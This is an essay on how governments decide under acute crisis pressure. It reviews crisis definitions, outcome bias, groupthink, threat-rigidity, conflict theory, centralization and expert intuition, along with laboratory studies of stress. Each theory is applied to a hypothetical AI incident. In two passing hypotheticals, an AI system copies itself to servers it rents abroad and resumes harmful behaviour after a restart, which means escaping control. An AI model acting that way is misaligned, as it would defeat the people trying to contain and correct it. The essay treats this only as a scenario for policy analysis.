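# How well governments decide under acute crisis pressure

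## What makes a crisis acute and a decision good

The study of crisis decision-making concerns how governments and other organisations choose when a threat is serious and time is short. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, either through misuse or through its own uninstructed actions. Such an incident could put a cabinet in that position within hours. Ministers would have to choose between ordering the developer to shut the system down, restricting who may use it, and waiting until engineers know what happened. It is unclear whether they could form a coherent technical policy in a few hours or days.

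### Threat, time and surprise

Much of the research starts from a definition by the American political scientist Charles Hermann, in *International Crisis as a Situational Variable*. He defines a crisis as a situation that threatens decision-makers' high-priority goals, leaves them little time to respond "before the decision is transformed", and surprises them by occurring at all. The time limit depends on how the situation develops rather than on a fixed date. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American leaders believed their time would run out when the Soviet missiles became operational, because any later attempt to remove them might provoke a launch.

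Hermann treated each trait as a matter of degree, and as something the decision-makers perceive. A crisis is then one corner of a cube whose dimensions are threat, time and awareness. Each neighbouring corner differs in one trait, so comparing them shows what that trait contributes. Without surprise, a government probably has a plan ready. The Soviet Union began restricting traffic to Berlin in January 1948, and the American commander, General Clay, proposed an airlift by early April. When the Soviets stopped traffic on 24 June, he called for the airlift to begin the next day. When a surprise leaves more time, officials can search for new ideas. In February 1947 Britain surprised Washington with the news that it would stop funding Greece from April, and over the following fifteen weeks American officials arrived at the Marshall Plan.

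Later scholars have mostly objected to surprise as a defining element of crisis. Brecher (1979), in *State Behavior in International Crisis*, dropped it because of two cases. The Berlin confrontation of 1961 did not surprise American leaders, and Egypt's closing of the Straits of Tiran in 1967 did not surprise Israeli leaders, yet in both cases the threat put them under stress and changed how they decided. The Berlin case lasted three months and the Tiran case three weeks, so Brecher also replaced "short" time with "finite" time. In his account, leaders are under pressure when they have less time than the problem needs, so a 48-hour deadline is much harder on them if the problem takes four days to solve than if it takes one.

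Brecher's argument from cases is weaker than it looks, since Hermann had already excluded Berlin in 1961 from his definition of a crisis, as an anticipated threat with time to deliberate. Brecher's statistical evidence is better. Hermann hypothesized that threat, short time and surprise together produce a different kind of decision from any one or two of them, but a 1974 test by the political scientist Linda Brady, which Brecher cites, found no such combined effect. Brecher also cites Hermann's own simulations, in which surprise did not correlate with threat or with time. That result shows only that surprise varies independently of the other two, which is no reason to drop it from the definition. Brecher reports that by 1977 Hermann agreed that a crisis need not involve surprise, though surprise could increase time pressure.

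Two alternative definitions have since become common. Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2007), in *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004*, a large dataset of crises between states, require a threat to basic values, finite time and a high probability of military hostilities. That definition suits the study of war but would exclude most floods, epidemics and AI incidents. Boin and 't Hart (2007), in *The Crisis Approach*, keep threat and urgency but replace Hermann's surprise with uncertainty about what is happening, how bad it will get, and what each possible response would do. This change is useful for AI because a government may have expected an incident for years and still not know, when it happens, which system did the damage or why.

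In *Transboundary Crises through the Eyes of Policymakers*, Hermann and Dayton (2014) studied 81 crises and found that perceived urgency and surprise both helped shape how policymakers decided. It therefore seems best to keep surprise in the definition, as a matter of degree. An acute crisis is then a situation that decision-makers see as a serious threat, with little time to respond and some surprise.

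### Judging the decision apart from the result

Process quality is how well a group searched for options, weighed evidence and planned. Outcome quality is how far the results served the group's aims. Outcomes depend partly on chance, so a cabinet may succeed after deciding carelessly or fail after deciding well. Anyone studying whether pressure damages decisions has to judge process and outcome separately, which people find surprisingly hard.

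Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave students the case of a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from the operation. The students rated the physician's decision to operate on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). On average they gave it 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions.

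Two errors can produce such a result. The first is hindsight bias, in which someone who hears that the patient died comes to believe that death had been likely all along and that the physician should have seen it coming. Fischhoff showed in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* that people who learn an outcome judge it to have been more probable, and that they are largely unaware of the change. The second is outcome bias, in which someone accepts that the risk was 8 per cent but still judges the physician more harshly because the patient died. Baron and Hershey stated the odds in the question to isolate this second error.

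Their experiment had only 20 participants, who saw both versions and sometimes remembered their earlier answers. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. The gap grew, with the decision rated 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure. The bias appeared even among the 44 participants who said that outcomes should not count, though most of the others thought they should. Because the study used a single medical vignette, it is weak evidence of how large the effect is when the public judges a minister, but there is little doubt about the direction.

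Outcomes provide some evidence of how good a decision was. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result is a reasonable clue to a bad decision when nobody can find out what the decision-maker knew, and that the results of many similar decisions can help people estimate the odds. But they also note that people rarely set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. The documentary record of crises therefore over-represents failures, and the people who wrote it knew how each crisis had ended.

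### Seven faults of process

To judge a process on its own terms one needs a list of what to look for. The psychologist Irving Janis built one from historical disasters such as the Bay of Pigs invasion and the failure to foresee the attack on Pearl Harbor, and developed it with his colleague Leon Mann. Their seven symptoms of defective decision-making are, in plain words:

- The group considers only a few options.
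- It does not ask what all its aims are, or which of them matter most.
- It does not examine the risks of the option it prefers.
- It never goes back to the options it rejected early on.
- It searches poorly for information.
- It takes in selectively the information it does have.
- It makes no plan for what to do if the choice goes wrong.

The University of Oregon's *GroupThink*, a teaching outline of Janis's work, adds that such groups fail to consult outside experts or consider how other groups might react, two failures that matter for technical subjects.

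*Decision Making during International Crises* (Herek, Janis and Huth, 1987) used this list to score decisions in 19 crises that American presidents faced. Hindsight can still bias such scores, because a scorer who knows that a policy failed will find faults in its making more easily. The list also omits slowness, so a group that took three weeks to decide but avoided all seven faults would score perfectly, even if the damage was complete by the second day.

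### Five tests of a coherent technical policy

A sound process can still produce a policy that does not work, particularly when the subject is technical and the decision-makers lack technical expertise. In Boin and 't Hart's account of the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, for example, the plant's operators misread a warning signal and then applied the correct procedure for the problem they thought they had. This made the real problem worse. As the danger grew, they applied the procedure again, until somebody identified the true source of the trouble just in time.

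The seven symptoms might cover part of this under poor information search, but they leave out whether a measure suits the administration that has to carry it out. The five tests below include that. They are a working standard that does not come from the crisis literature, and the failures listed beside them are invented.

| Test | What it asks | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Right target | Does the measure act on what is causing the harm? | Ministers suspend a company's newest model, but the attackers were using an older one. |
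| Adequate instrument | Is the measure strong enough, and of the right kind, to have the intended effect? | The order closes the public website while business customers still reach the same model through their own software. |
| Consistency across agencies | Can people obey every part of the government at once? | The police order the developer to keep all user records; the privacy regulator orders it to delete them. |
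| Feasibility | Can the people who must carry it out do so in the time allowed? | A decree demands an inspection of every large model within 48 hours, and the state has six inspectors. |
| A way to revise it | Is there a date, a person and a criterion for changing or lifting the measure? | An emergency ban has no end date and nobody with the duty to review it. |

The test of whether a decision had the right target is prone to outcome bias, because weeks later everyone may know which system was at fault, and the ministers' first guess will look foolish. A fair assessment judges officials by what they knew, or could have found out, in the time they had. The five tests also don't assess whether the government's goal was right, so a measure could pass them all and still do far more harm than it prevented. Because the tests are fairly easy to pass, failing them is stronger evidence of a bad decision.

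### When haste is right

Writers in the checklist tradition value thoroughness and see haste as the danger. In *Tell It Like It Is*, Kelman, Sanders and colleagues doubt that this describes government. They found that outstanding executives valued decisiveness more than a comparison group did, and they suggest that "paralysis by analysis" may be as great a danger as groupthink, Janis's term for when a group's drive for agreement overrides its realistic appraisal of alternatives. Their finding concerns what good executives value and does not show that faster decisions turn out better. Still, it raises the question of how long a government ought to wait before deciding, which a list of faults cannot answer.

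A small model makes the trade-off exact. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and the unit of cost is arbitrary. Suppose that every hour of waiting costs L, because the harm continues. Suppose that a wrong choice costs C, and that the chance of choosing wrongly is p at the start and falls as evidence comes in, to p·e^(−kt) after t hours, where k is the speed of learning. A government that decides after t hours can then expect a total cost of

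L·t + C·p·e^(−kt)

The first term grows with delay and the second shrinks. One more hour of waiting reduces the expected cost of error by roughly k·C·p·e^(−kt), and it is worth taking as long as this exceeds L. Setting the two equal gives the best delay:

t = ln(kCp/L) / k, or zero if that is negative

Let a wrong choice cost 100, the initial chance of error be 40 per cent, and k be 0.05, so that the chance of error halves about every 14 hours. At the outset an hour of waiting then saves 0.05 × 100 × 0.4 = 2. The best delay depends on how this compares with the hourly harm:

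| Cost of waiting per hour (L) | Best delay | Chance of error at that point | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | about 42 hours | 5% | 15 |
| 0.5 | about 28 hours | 10% | 24 |
| 1 | about 14 hours | 20% | 34 |
| 2 or more | none: act at once | 40% | 40 (if the choice is immediate) |

If each hour of delay adds a loss of 0.5, the expected loss is 40 for deciding immediately and about 37 for waiting three days, so waiting is only slightly better. In the bottom row, ministers are right to act despite a 40 per cent chance of being wrong, but if they are wrong, an inquiry will probably find that they rushed.

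Slow learning is also a reason to decide quickly. If the chance of error halves only every 55 hours, the best delay is zero even when the loss from waiting is just 0.5 an hour, because the evidence arrives too slowly to make up for that loss. Doubts that no investigation will remove also shorten the best delay. If half of the initial 40 per cent chance of error cannot be removed, the best delay at L = 0.5 drops from 28 hours to 14.

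The model assumes that the hourly harm is constant, but the missiles in Cuba threatened a sudden change once they were ready, and an AI system that is copying itself might do more damage every hour. It also treats every wrong choice as equally harmful, although a mistaken restriction that officials can lift the next morning does much less harm than one that destroys evidence. It allows only one decision, whereas a government can often take an interim measure, a limited and reversible step that lowers L and gives it time to learn while it prepares the main decision. Finally, the model takes L, C, p and k as given, but no cabinet knows them, and it has to guess them from the same poor information in the same hours it has for the decision itself.

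The most doubtful assumption is that error falls with time. Evidence reduces error only if somebody looks for it and the group is willing to hear it. Tired ministers who settled on an answer in the first hour may spend the next 27 hours defending it. If so, k is close to zero and the delay leads to almost no reduction in error.

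## Theories of how threat and urgency change decisions

The main theories of crisis decision-making disagree about whether people keep learning while under threat. Threat-rigidity and groupthink both predict that a threatened group will take in less new information. Conflict theory predicts that moderate stress makes people search for information more carefully and that only extreme stress stops them. Research on experienced professionals suggests that they often need very little time to decide.

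### Threat-rigidity

Threat-rigidity is the hypothesis that threat narrows the information people use, concentrates control and makes familiar responses more likely. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat rigidity effects in organizational behavior*, developed it from earlier research on stressed individuals, on groups and on organisations in trouble. They proposed that all three respond to threat in much the same way.

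Threat causes stress in individuals, and stress narrows their attention. They watch fewer cues and rely more on what they already believed. With little new information, they fall back on their dominant response, the one they have practised most. A finance minister who ended the last emergency by guaranteeing bank deposits will tend to guarantee them again.

A group's response to threat depends on whom its members blame and whether they expect to win. According to Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a summary of the article, members who blame an outside source and think they can prevail unite behind their leader. They press each other to agree, ignore solutions that differ from the favoured one, and leave more of the decision to the dominant members. If they blame the group itself or expect to lose, the theory predicts that cohesion falls, people challenge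 the leader and dissent openly, and control loosens. In an AI incident, a cabinet might unite if foreign criminals had misused a commercial model, but quarrel if the system that failed was one its own health ministry had installed.

A set of study notes on the article, *threat rigidity hypothesi* (2008), lists scarce resources, competition and shrinking markets as the usual threats to organisations. Messages overload communication channels, so managers process a smaller share of them, rely on prior knowledge and communicate in simpler terms. Authority moves upwards, procedures become more formal, and the organisation cuts costs. Cost-cutting concerns firms more than cabinets, but the other changes could easily occur in a ministry whose switchboard and inboxes are full.

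Staw and his co-authors thought rigidity could help or harm, depending on the threat. A response becomes dominant because it has worked before, so if a new threat is a variation on an old one, people who use that response at once save time and lose little by ignoring fresh information. If the situation has changed radically, the old response does nothing or makes matters worse, and people whose attention has narrowed are slow to notice. Psych Safety reports that the 1981 article therefore calls the effect two-edged, since it can raise an organisation's chance of survival and its chance of extinction. *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, by Plotnick and Turoff, applies the idea to emergency management and similarly concludes that habitual responses can work but often fail against a large, unforeseen and new threat.

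For example, the practised response to malicious software is to disconnect the infected machines, which works well for most attacks. But if an AI system has already copied itself to servers it rents abroad, disconnecting the original machines would leave the copies running and might cut investigators off from the best record of what the system did. A cabinet affected by threat-rigidity would tend to stop looking for the information it needs to tell these two situations apart.

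The hypothesis would be weakened if threatened people searched more widely than others, shared control more broadly or dropped their habits sooner. Some of its predictions can also fail while others hold. *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) reviews group research, including a management simulation by Gladstein and Reilly in which threat restricted the use of information but did not concentrate control. In a thesis on decisions under threat, Laycock found that threatened participants performed worse but were less likely to persist with one choice, the opposite of rigidity. A fair test on groups has to establish beforehand whom the members blame and whether they expect to win. Otherwise, a researcher who finds loose control and open dissent can decide afterwards that the group must have expected to lose, and count the result as support for the theory.

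DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, reviewed more than four decades of work and concluded that threat-rigidity theory is popular in many fields, but that studies using it have not kept to its assumptions and core arguments and have done little to develop it. They call for work on which kinds of threat produce rigidity, under what conditions it appears, and how its effects pass between levels and change over time. Finding that a threatened firm acts cautiously does not test the theory unless the study also examines whether restricted information and constricted control led to the caution.

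The original evidence was also thin. Psych Safety notes that the research on individuals came largely from the 1940s and 1950s, and that the 1981 paper described its conclusions as speculative because the studies it combined used overlapping rather than equivalent ideas of threat and control. It may well be true that threat can narrow attention, but it is still only a plausible proposal that the whole sequence occurs in parallel in ministers, cabinets and ministries.

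### Groupthink

Janis developed his theory of groupthink, published in 1972 and extended in 1982, from historical cases. He contrasted four decisions that went badly (the neglect of Pearl Harbor's defences, the escalation of the Korean War, the Bay of Pigs and the escalation in Vietnam) with two that went well (the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis). He argued that in the bad cases the group members' wish to stay united overrode their judgement.

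Aldag and Fuller describe groupthink theory as a causal chain that begins with cohesion, which is necessary for groupthink but not sufficient. Faults in how the group is set up make groupthink more likely: the group has little contact with outsiders, the leader pushes a preferred answer, no rule requires a methodical procedure, and the members share a background and an ideology. The situation adds stress when the group faces an outside threat and has little hope of finding a better solution than the leader's, or when recent failures, the difficulty of the task or the lack of any morally acceptable option have lowered its confidence.

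These conditions lead to a drive for agreement, which Janis thought an observer could recognise by eight signs. Members believe that the group is invulnerable and that its cause is moral. They explain away warnings and hold stereotyped views of their opponents. They censor their own doubts, take silence for unanimity and put pressure on anyone who dissents. Some appoint themselves "mindguards" and keep unwelcome information from the rest. The drive for agreement then causes the seven symptoms of defective decision-making, which make failure more likely.

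In an AI incident, a prime minister might open the emergency meeting by saying that a certain model must come off the market tonight. Her science adviser might suspect that the attackers used a different model but keep quiet because everybody else seems to agree. His silence would make the agreement look unanimous to the next person with doubts. Outside the room, an aide might decide not to disturb the meeting with a note from the developer that supports the adviser's suspicion.

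If one cause lies behind all eight signs and all seven symptoms in Janis's theory, they should rise and fall together. Aldag and Fuller's main objection is that nobody has shown that they do. Montanari and Moorhead built scales to measure them in a sample of 61, and the eight signs reduced to five factors and the seven symptoms to three. They concluded that Janis's variables lacked "sufficient stability" when turned into scales, though their sample was too small to analyse the whole model at once.

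Janis's own cases cause a similar difficulty. McCauley re-examined them, counting the missile crisis as two decisions, and looked for the antecedents of groupthink in each of the resulting eight. Cohesion and external threat were high in all eight, including the two good decisions, so neither could explain why some went wrong. That left six antecedents that might distinguish the good decisions from the bad. In the six decisions that McCauley classed as groupthink, these antecedents were present in 21 of 36 possible instances, but all six appeared together only in the Watergate cover-up, which Janis had added to his cases in 1982. Without Watergate, they were present in 15 of 30 instances (50 per cent), compared with 5 of 12 (42 per cent) in the two good decisions, a difference that means very little with so few cases.

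In the cases McCauley compared, external threat explains the failures no better than cohesion does, because the good decisions were made under external threat too. In their 1981 paper on threat-rigidity, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton had observed that every groupthink case involved an external threat, and suggested that threat rather than cohesion might set off groupthink.

Another criticism is that Janis set out to study fiascoes. Aldag and Fuller point out that there is more to a football team's performance than avoiding fumbles, and that studying only failures cannot show what causes them, since the same features may be common in successes. For example, most groups that finish a task show pressure towards consensus, which does no harm if the majority is right.

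Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, gives the reply of groupthink's defenders. He repeats a proposal from his and Lindoerfer's study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster that groupthink be identified by the overall pattern of signs, even if some are missing. He also questions whether experiments have tested cohesion. Experimenters have usually put together students who were friends, or told strangers that they would get on well, and these methods may not make people see themselves as a group in the way a war cabinet does. Some of the theory has also held up. In most experiments, groups offer fewer facts and options when their leaders push their own solution, and there is some evidence that poor procedures do harm.

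The reply on cohesion is reasonable, but the appeal to an overall pattern needs a rule for how much of the pattern must be present. Without one, almost any bad decision will count as groupthink. Janis saw this danger and insisted in 1989 that practically all the signs be present, along with the antecedents and the symptoms of defective decision-making. Esser and Lindoerfer admitted that the defects they found at *Challenger* might fit any theory of poor decision-making. Even the result on leadership is less impressive than it sounds, because a leader who promotes one answer and closes off the others has, almost by definition, caused an incomplete survey of alternatives.

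It seems safest to drop the idea of groupthink as a syndrome and keep the separate warnings about leaders who speak first and meetings without a procedure, both of which a government can address before a crisis begins. Urgency may matter less than people assume. Esser notes that neither McCauley nor a later study by Tetlock and colleagues found that situational factors such as time pressure predicted groupthink. But McCauley's cases all involved serious threat, so they cannot show how the same groups would have behaved in calmer conditions.

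### Conflict theory

Groupthink became part of a wider conflict theory of decision making that Janis and Mann published in *Decision Making* (1977). They distinguished the "cold" thinking that people apply to routine problems from "hot" thinking about matters that frighten or divide them. The conflict is internal, and it causes stress because a person faces serious losses whichever option they choose. How people cope depends on how they answer four questions, usually without putting them into words.

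| Question | What people do if the answer is no | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| Are the risks serious if we carry on as we are? | They carry on without further thought. | Low |
| Are the risks serious if we change course? | They adopt the most obvious new course without examining it. | Low |
| Can we realistically hope to find something better? | Defensive avoidance: they delay, leave the choice to others, or talk themselves into the least objectionable option. | High |
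| Is there time to search and deliberate? | Hypervigilance: they search frantically, change their minds and seize on whatever promises quick relief. | Very high |

If the answer to every question is yes, people are vigilant, meaning they search carefully for options and weigh the evidence fairly. Vigilance comes with moderate stress, because the danger is serious enough to make people work and they still believe the work may succeed. Janis and Mann regarded groupthink as defensive avoidance by a whole group.

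Conflict theory and threat-rigidity make different predictions that researchers can test. Under threat-rigidity, search should narrow as threat increases, whereas under conflict theory it should improve as stress rises from low to moderate, then collapse as stress rises further. Under high stress, threat-rigidity predicts that people will cling to one habitual response, while conflict theory predicts that they will become hypervigilant and jump between responses. Laycock found that threatened participants were less persistent and more responsive to short-term rewards, which looks more like hypervigilance, though choices in a computer task are very different from a cabinet's.

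Careful deliberation by people who believed they had neither time nor hope would count strongly against the theory. So would careless deliberation by people who took the danger seriously and believed they had both. The theory's weak point is the word "moderate", because if a historian infers from a calm discussion that stress was moderate, no case could contradict it. A proper test must establish separately what the participants believed about the time and the options, for example from notes they made before the discussion.

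A government can change two of the answers during the crisis. An interim measure, such as suspending one feature of an AI service overnight, can change "there is no time" to "we have until morning". An engineer who explains that the developer can block one kind of request without closing the whole service may give ministers hope of a better option. Too much reassurance can also stop the search, because ministers who come to believe that the risk is slight will see no need to continue. The theory concerns perceived time, so a cabinet that thinks it has three days when it has six hours may deliberate well but finish too late.

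### Why decisions move to the top

Many writers on crisis expect centralization, the movement of decisions to fewer people at a higher level, for several reasons. One is threat-rigidity. Another is speed, because five people can agree sooner than fifty. A third is authority. Boin, 't Hart and Kuipers observe in a later version of *The Crisis Approach* that crises raise questions junior officials in a democracy cannot properly settle alone, such as whether to deploy the military, use lethal force or restrict civil liberties. Citizens and journalists also expect leaders to be visibly in charge, whether or not that is the best arrangement.

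The need for coordination is also a practical argument for centralising decisions. When two agencies issue conflicting orders, somebody above both has to choose between them. A single group at the centre should therefore do well on consistency across agencies, one of the five tests of coherent technical policy.

*Crisis Decision-Making* ('t Hart, Rosenthal and Kouzmin, 1993) reconsidered the thesis by examining small groups, intervention by central government and doctrines of crisis government. These are worth separating because a prime minister may consult fewer advisers without taking any power from the regions, and an emergency law may move powers to the centre on paper while local officials still make the important decisions.

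One argument against centralising decisions is that information about what is going wrong usually starts at the bottom, and each level it passes through delays it and removes detail. The people at the top can also become a bottleneck, since every question waits for the same few of them. Boin and 't Hart report that many pivotal crisis decisions emerge at various points in a network of organisations rather than from leaders or small groups of senior policymakers, and that delegation usually makes the response more resilient. They would have central officials step in when the organisations clash or when events overwhelm local capacity. ICMA, an association of local government managers, frames the choice in terms of information, coordination and time, which can favour different answers within a single emergency.

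In an AI incident, legal authority and technical knowledge would probably be sharply divided. Only ministers, or regulators with strong legal powers, could order a company to withdraw a product that millions of people use. But the only people able to tell which system caused the harm might be a few engineers at the developer and at the firm that hosts it. If senior officials take over the decision without involving those engineers, the government may produce a consistent policy that targets the wrong system.

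The centralization thesis would fail as a prediction if important decisions stayed at the usual levels during crises or spread to more bodies. Evidence either way would not settle whether governments should centralize, because they might regularly centralize when they shouldn't, or leave decisions scattered because nobody had taken charge.

### The case for fast expert judgement

All of these theories treat a quick decision among few options as a sign that something may have gone wrong, partly because of the cases scholars have chosen to study. According to Pearson and Clair, in an article reprinted in Boin's *Crisis Management* (2008), a core assumption of cognitive research on organisational crises is that crises arise or get out of control because managers and operators responded irrationally. Researchers who start from this assumption will find plenty of errors, but they are less likely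 to study the many emergencies that a competent person resolved in ten minutes.

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult incidents and found that they seldom compared options. Klein called their approach recognition-primed decision-making. The commander recognises a situation as a familiar type, and so knows which cues to watch, which goals make sense, what ought to happen next, and what action is typical. The commander then imagines carrying out that action in this particular building, and orders it if it works in the imagination. If it would run into trouble, the commander adjusts it, and turns to another option only if that fails. Boin and 't Hart similarly describe trained operators as matching the situation to mental slides of earlier ones and taking the decision that comes with the slide.

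In one of Klein's best-known cases, a lieutenant's crew was spraying water on what seemed to be a kitchen fire. The fire did not respond as it should have, the living room was too hot, and the house was oddly quiet. The lieutenant did not know that the house had a basement, or that the main fire was there, directly beneath his crew. He ordered everyone out because the situation did not fit the pattern of a kitchen fire, and the floor collapsed shortly afterwards.

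The lieutenant's decision would score very poorly on Janis and Mann's checklist. He considered one option, consulted nobody, did not reconsider rejected alternatives and gave little thought to the drawbacks of leaving. Yet he was right to leave, and carefully surveying the alternatives might have killed his crew. The case also fits poorly with threat-rigidity, because the lieutenant abandoned the routine response. He could do so because he knew from experience how an ordinary kitchen fire behaves and recognized that this one was different, which a beginner would not have known.

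On this view, an expert's first option is usually good enough, so urgency does little to worsen decisions. Strong evidence against it would be that experts' later options were regularly much better than their first, or that their decisions became much worse when time ran short. Klein's interviews cannot rule out either possibility, because the commanders described their decisions after they knew how the fires had ended, and people tend to remember lucky guesses as recognition.

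Daniel Kahneman, who spent much of his career documenting the errors of intuition, worked with Klein to find out when each of them was right. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's fast judgement. The environment must contain visible cues that are reliably connected with what will happen or with which action will work. The expert must also have had long practice, with feedback quick and clear enough to learn those cues. Outcomes can still be uncertain. Poker, for example, involves a lot of chance, but the odds are stable and a player can learn them.

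Firefighters and intensive-care nurses often meet both conditions, but people who forecast political events years ahead do not, because the cues are weak and the answers come late. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein cite a doctor who accurately predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and was giving them the disease. His confidence must have grown with every success, which is why Kahneman and Klein warn against treating confidence as evidence of sound judgement.

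### Does a first serious AI incident meet the conditions?

A security team that deals with stolen passwords and unusual network traffic every week sees regular cues and soon learns whether its diagnosis was correct. If that team says an intruder is using a certain account and it should be closed now, a minister has good reason not to ask for an options paper. Boin and 't Hart distinguish unique crises from variations on a theme, and much of the technical work in an AI incident may be a variation on ordinary computer security.

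The conditions look much weaker for judgements about what the AI system will do next. A developer may have changed the model since the last incident, so a cue that was reliable for the old version may be useless for the new one. The same log entry could come from a person giving harmful instructions or from a system acting without instructions. Feedback is also poor. If officials cut off access and the damage stops, the cutoff may have worked or the attacker may have already finished. Trying something to see what happens is risky too. Pearson and Clair quote the organisational theorist Karl Weick's remark that action that helps people understand a crisis "often intensifies the crisis".

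Ministers have almost none of these conditions. They have no practice with real incidents when their government faces its first serious one, and most will have moved to another post before anyone knows whether their policy worked. Exercises can supply some practice, but the feedback comes from whoever wrote the scenario. If the writer misunderstands how such systems behave, the players will learn the same mistake.

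Relying on expert judgement is most dangerous when the same person has had good conditions for learning some tasks and poor conditions for learning others. Kahneman and Klein point out that professionals can be skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, and often do not know which are which. An engineer who has correctly located dozens of intrusions may be just as confident in predicting that an AI system will not resume its behaviour after a restart, though she has never seen what one does in that situation. Ministers do not have time to check her technical reasoning, but they can ask how many times she has faced this question and how she found out whether she had been right.

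## Laboratory experiments on stress, time pressure and threatened groups

Historians can rarely isolate the effect of pressure because real crises differ in so many ways. An experimenter can give similar people the same problem, randomly assign them to a calm or a pressured version, and attribute any systematic difference to the pressure. But the participants are mostly students, and ethics committees allow only mild threats.

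Many of these experiments report an effect size called d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If d is 0.2, a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other group about 56% of the time. If d is 1, this happens about 76% of the time.

### Searching against the clock

*Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986) tested how a deadline affects the search for information. Sixteen Duke University undergraduates made a series of choices between gambles. Each problem offered four gambles with four possible payoffs, from one cent to $9.99. The computer hid every figure behind a box that opened only while the student pointed the mouse at it, so it could record what each student looked at, for how long and in what order. Each student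 made 40 choices, half with no time limit and half within 15 seconds, and played one of the chosen gambles for real money.

| Average per choice | No time limit | 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Items of information opened | 35.0 | 16.7 |
| Total time spent looking | 25.7 seconds | 8.1 seconds |
| Time per item | 0.67 seconds | 0.49 seconds |
| Share of time on the most likely outcome | 37% | 40% |
| Share of time on probabilities | 25% | 29% |

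The students sped up, opening four or five more items in 8.1 seconds than the 12 or so they would have opened at their unhurried pace. They also filtered, giving a slightly larger share of their time to the most important information. And they moved towards simpler rules, comparing all the gambles on one outcome instead of working through each gamble as a whole. The evidence for this last change is the weakest, since its main measure narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In later work, Payne and his co-authors put the three responses in order, with people hurrying first, filtering when hurrying is not enough, and changing their rule only when time is very short.

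Switching to a simpler rule can be sensible. In the same report, Payne and colleagues simulated ten decision rules and found that, under severe time pressure, the rule that weighs all the information became less accurate than several shortcuts. A shortcut needs fewer steps, so it is further along when time runs out. But no single shortcut did well in every kind of problem, and people do not adapt perfectly. In experiments by Zakay and Wooler, cited in the report, people chose the option with the highest total value less often when under time pressure.

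The students could also see the probability of each outcome on the screen, so they could tell which one deserved attention. But in the first hours of an AI incident, ministers may not know whether the most important fact is who was using the system, which version it was, or whether copies are running elsewhere. They will still have to filter the information they receive, and may discard the fact they most need.

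### Stress and the appetite for risk

*Effects of Stress on Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Starcke and Brand, 2016) pooled 32 data sets with 1,829 participants. In the experiments, people made risky choices after either a stressful task, such as giving a speech to a stern panel, or a neutral one. Stress made people seek rewards and take risks slightly more (d = 0.17). The effect was 0.26 in tasks where taking risks was a losing strategy and practically zero in the others.

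An effect of 0.17 means that a stressed person makes a riskier choice than an unstressed one only about 55 times in 100, and the direction of the effect is doubtful. In *Making decisions immediately post-stress*, a brain-imaging experiment, stressed participants chose a risky lottery less often than a certain win. The paper suggests that they preferred the certain win because it took less thought. Sex differences do not explain the conflicting results. *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions* lists experiments in which stress made men bolder and women more cautious, others in which it made men more cautious, and others in which the sexes did not differ.

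*No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, a meta-analysis of 11 studies, tested a version of conflict theory's prediction that people under the most extreme stress grab whatever brings quick relief. It found no consistent difference between stressed and unstressed people in how they chose between a small sum now and a larger one later. The pooled estimate was imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.57 to 0.20, so a moderate effect in one direction is still possible.

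We therefore can't confidently predict whether a frightened minister will ban too much or too little. There is better evidence that stress impairs the mental abilities a minister needs for a complicated problem. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (2016), another meta-analysis, found that stress impairs working memory, which holds several facts in mind at once, and cognitive flexibility, which lets people switch between ways of looking at a problem. A minister would need both to check whether a shutdown order conflicts with a police request to preserve evidence.

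### Do stressed leaders listen?

Colleagues and officials may be able to make up for a minister's limits, but that depends on who speaks and who listens. The centralization thesis predicts that under stress, subordinates will defer more to leaders and leaders will listen less to subordinates. *Group Decision Making Under Stress* (Driskell and Salas, 1991) tested both predictions on 78 male students at a US Navy technical school.

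Each student met a recorded partner over what appeared to be a live video link. Half the students met a Lieutenant Webster, who outranked them, and the others met a Seaman Webster, whom they outranked. The experimenters told the students in the stress condition that tear gas would enter the room during the task, as in a drill they knew and disliked, but never released any. They also told these students that only their own final answers would count as the team's score.

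For each of 25 pairs of checkerboard patterns, the student judged which pattern contained more white, saw Webster's choice, and then gave a final answer. The experimenters had picked patterns with no clearly correct answer and arranged for Webster to disagree most of the time. They measured how often a student kept his own answer after a disagreement.

| Student's rank compared with his partner's | Kept his own answer, no stress | Kept his own answer, under stress |
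|---|---|---|
| Lower | 57% | 41% |
| Higher | 73% | 60% |

Stress made the junior men defer more, as the thesis predicts. Contrary to the thesis, it also made the senior men defer more, by nearly as much. A stressed senior deferred to a seaman almost as often as an unstressed junior deferred to a lieutenant. Driskell and Salas concluded that stress makes everybody in a small group more receptive to information from others.

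"Receptive" may be too strong a word. Webster stated a choice but gave no reasons for it, and the students couldn't tell whether it was better than their own. The experiment therefore measured whether they yielded, not whether they considered the advice. Driskell and Salas suggest that the men may have wanted to share the blame for a wrong answer. A prime minister who accepts an adviser's recommendation for that reason may not have weighed it.

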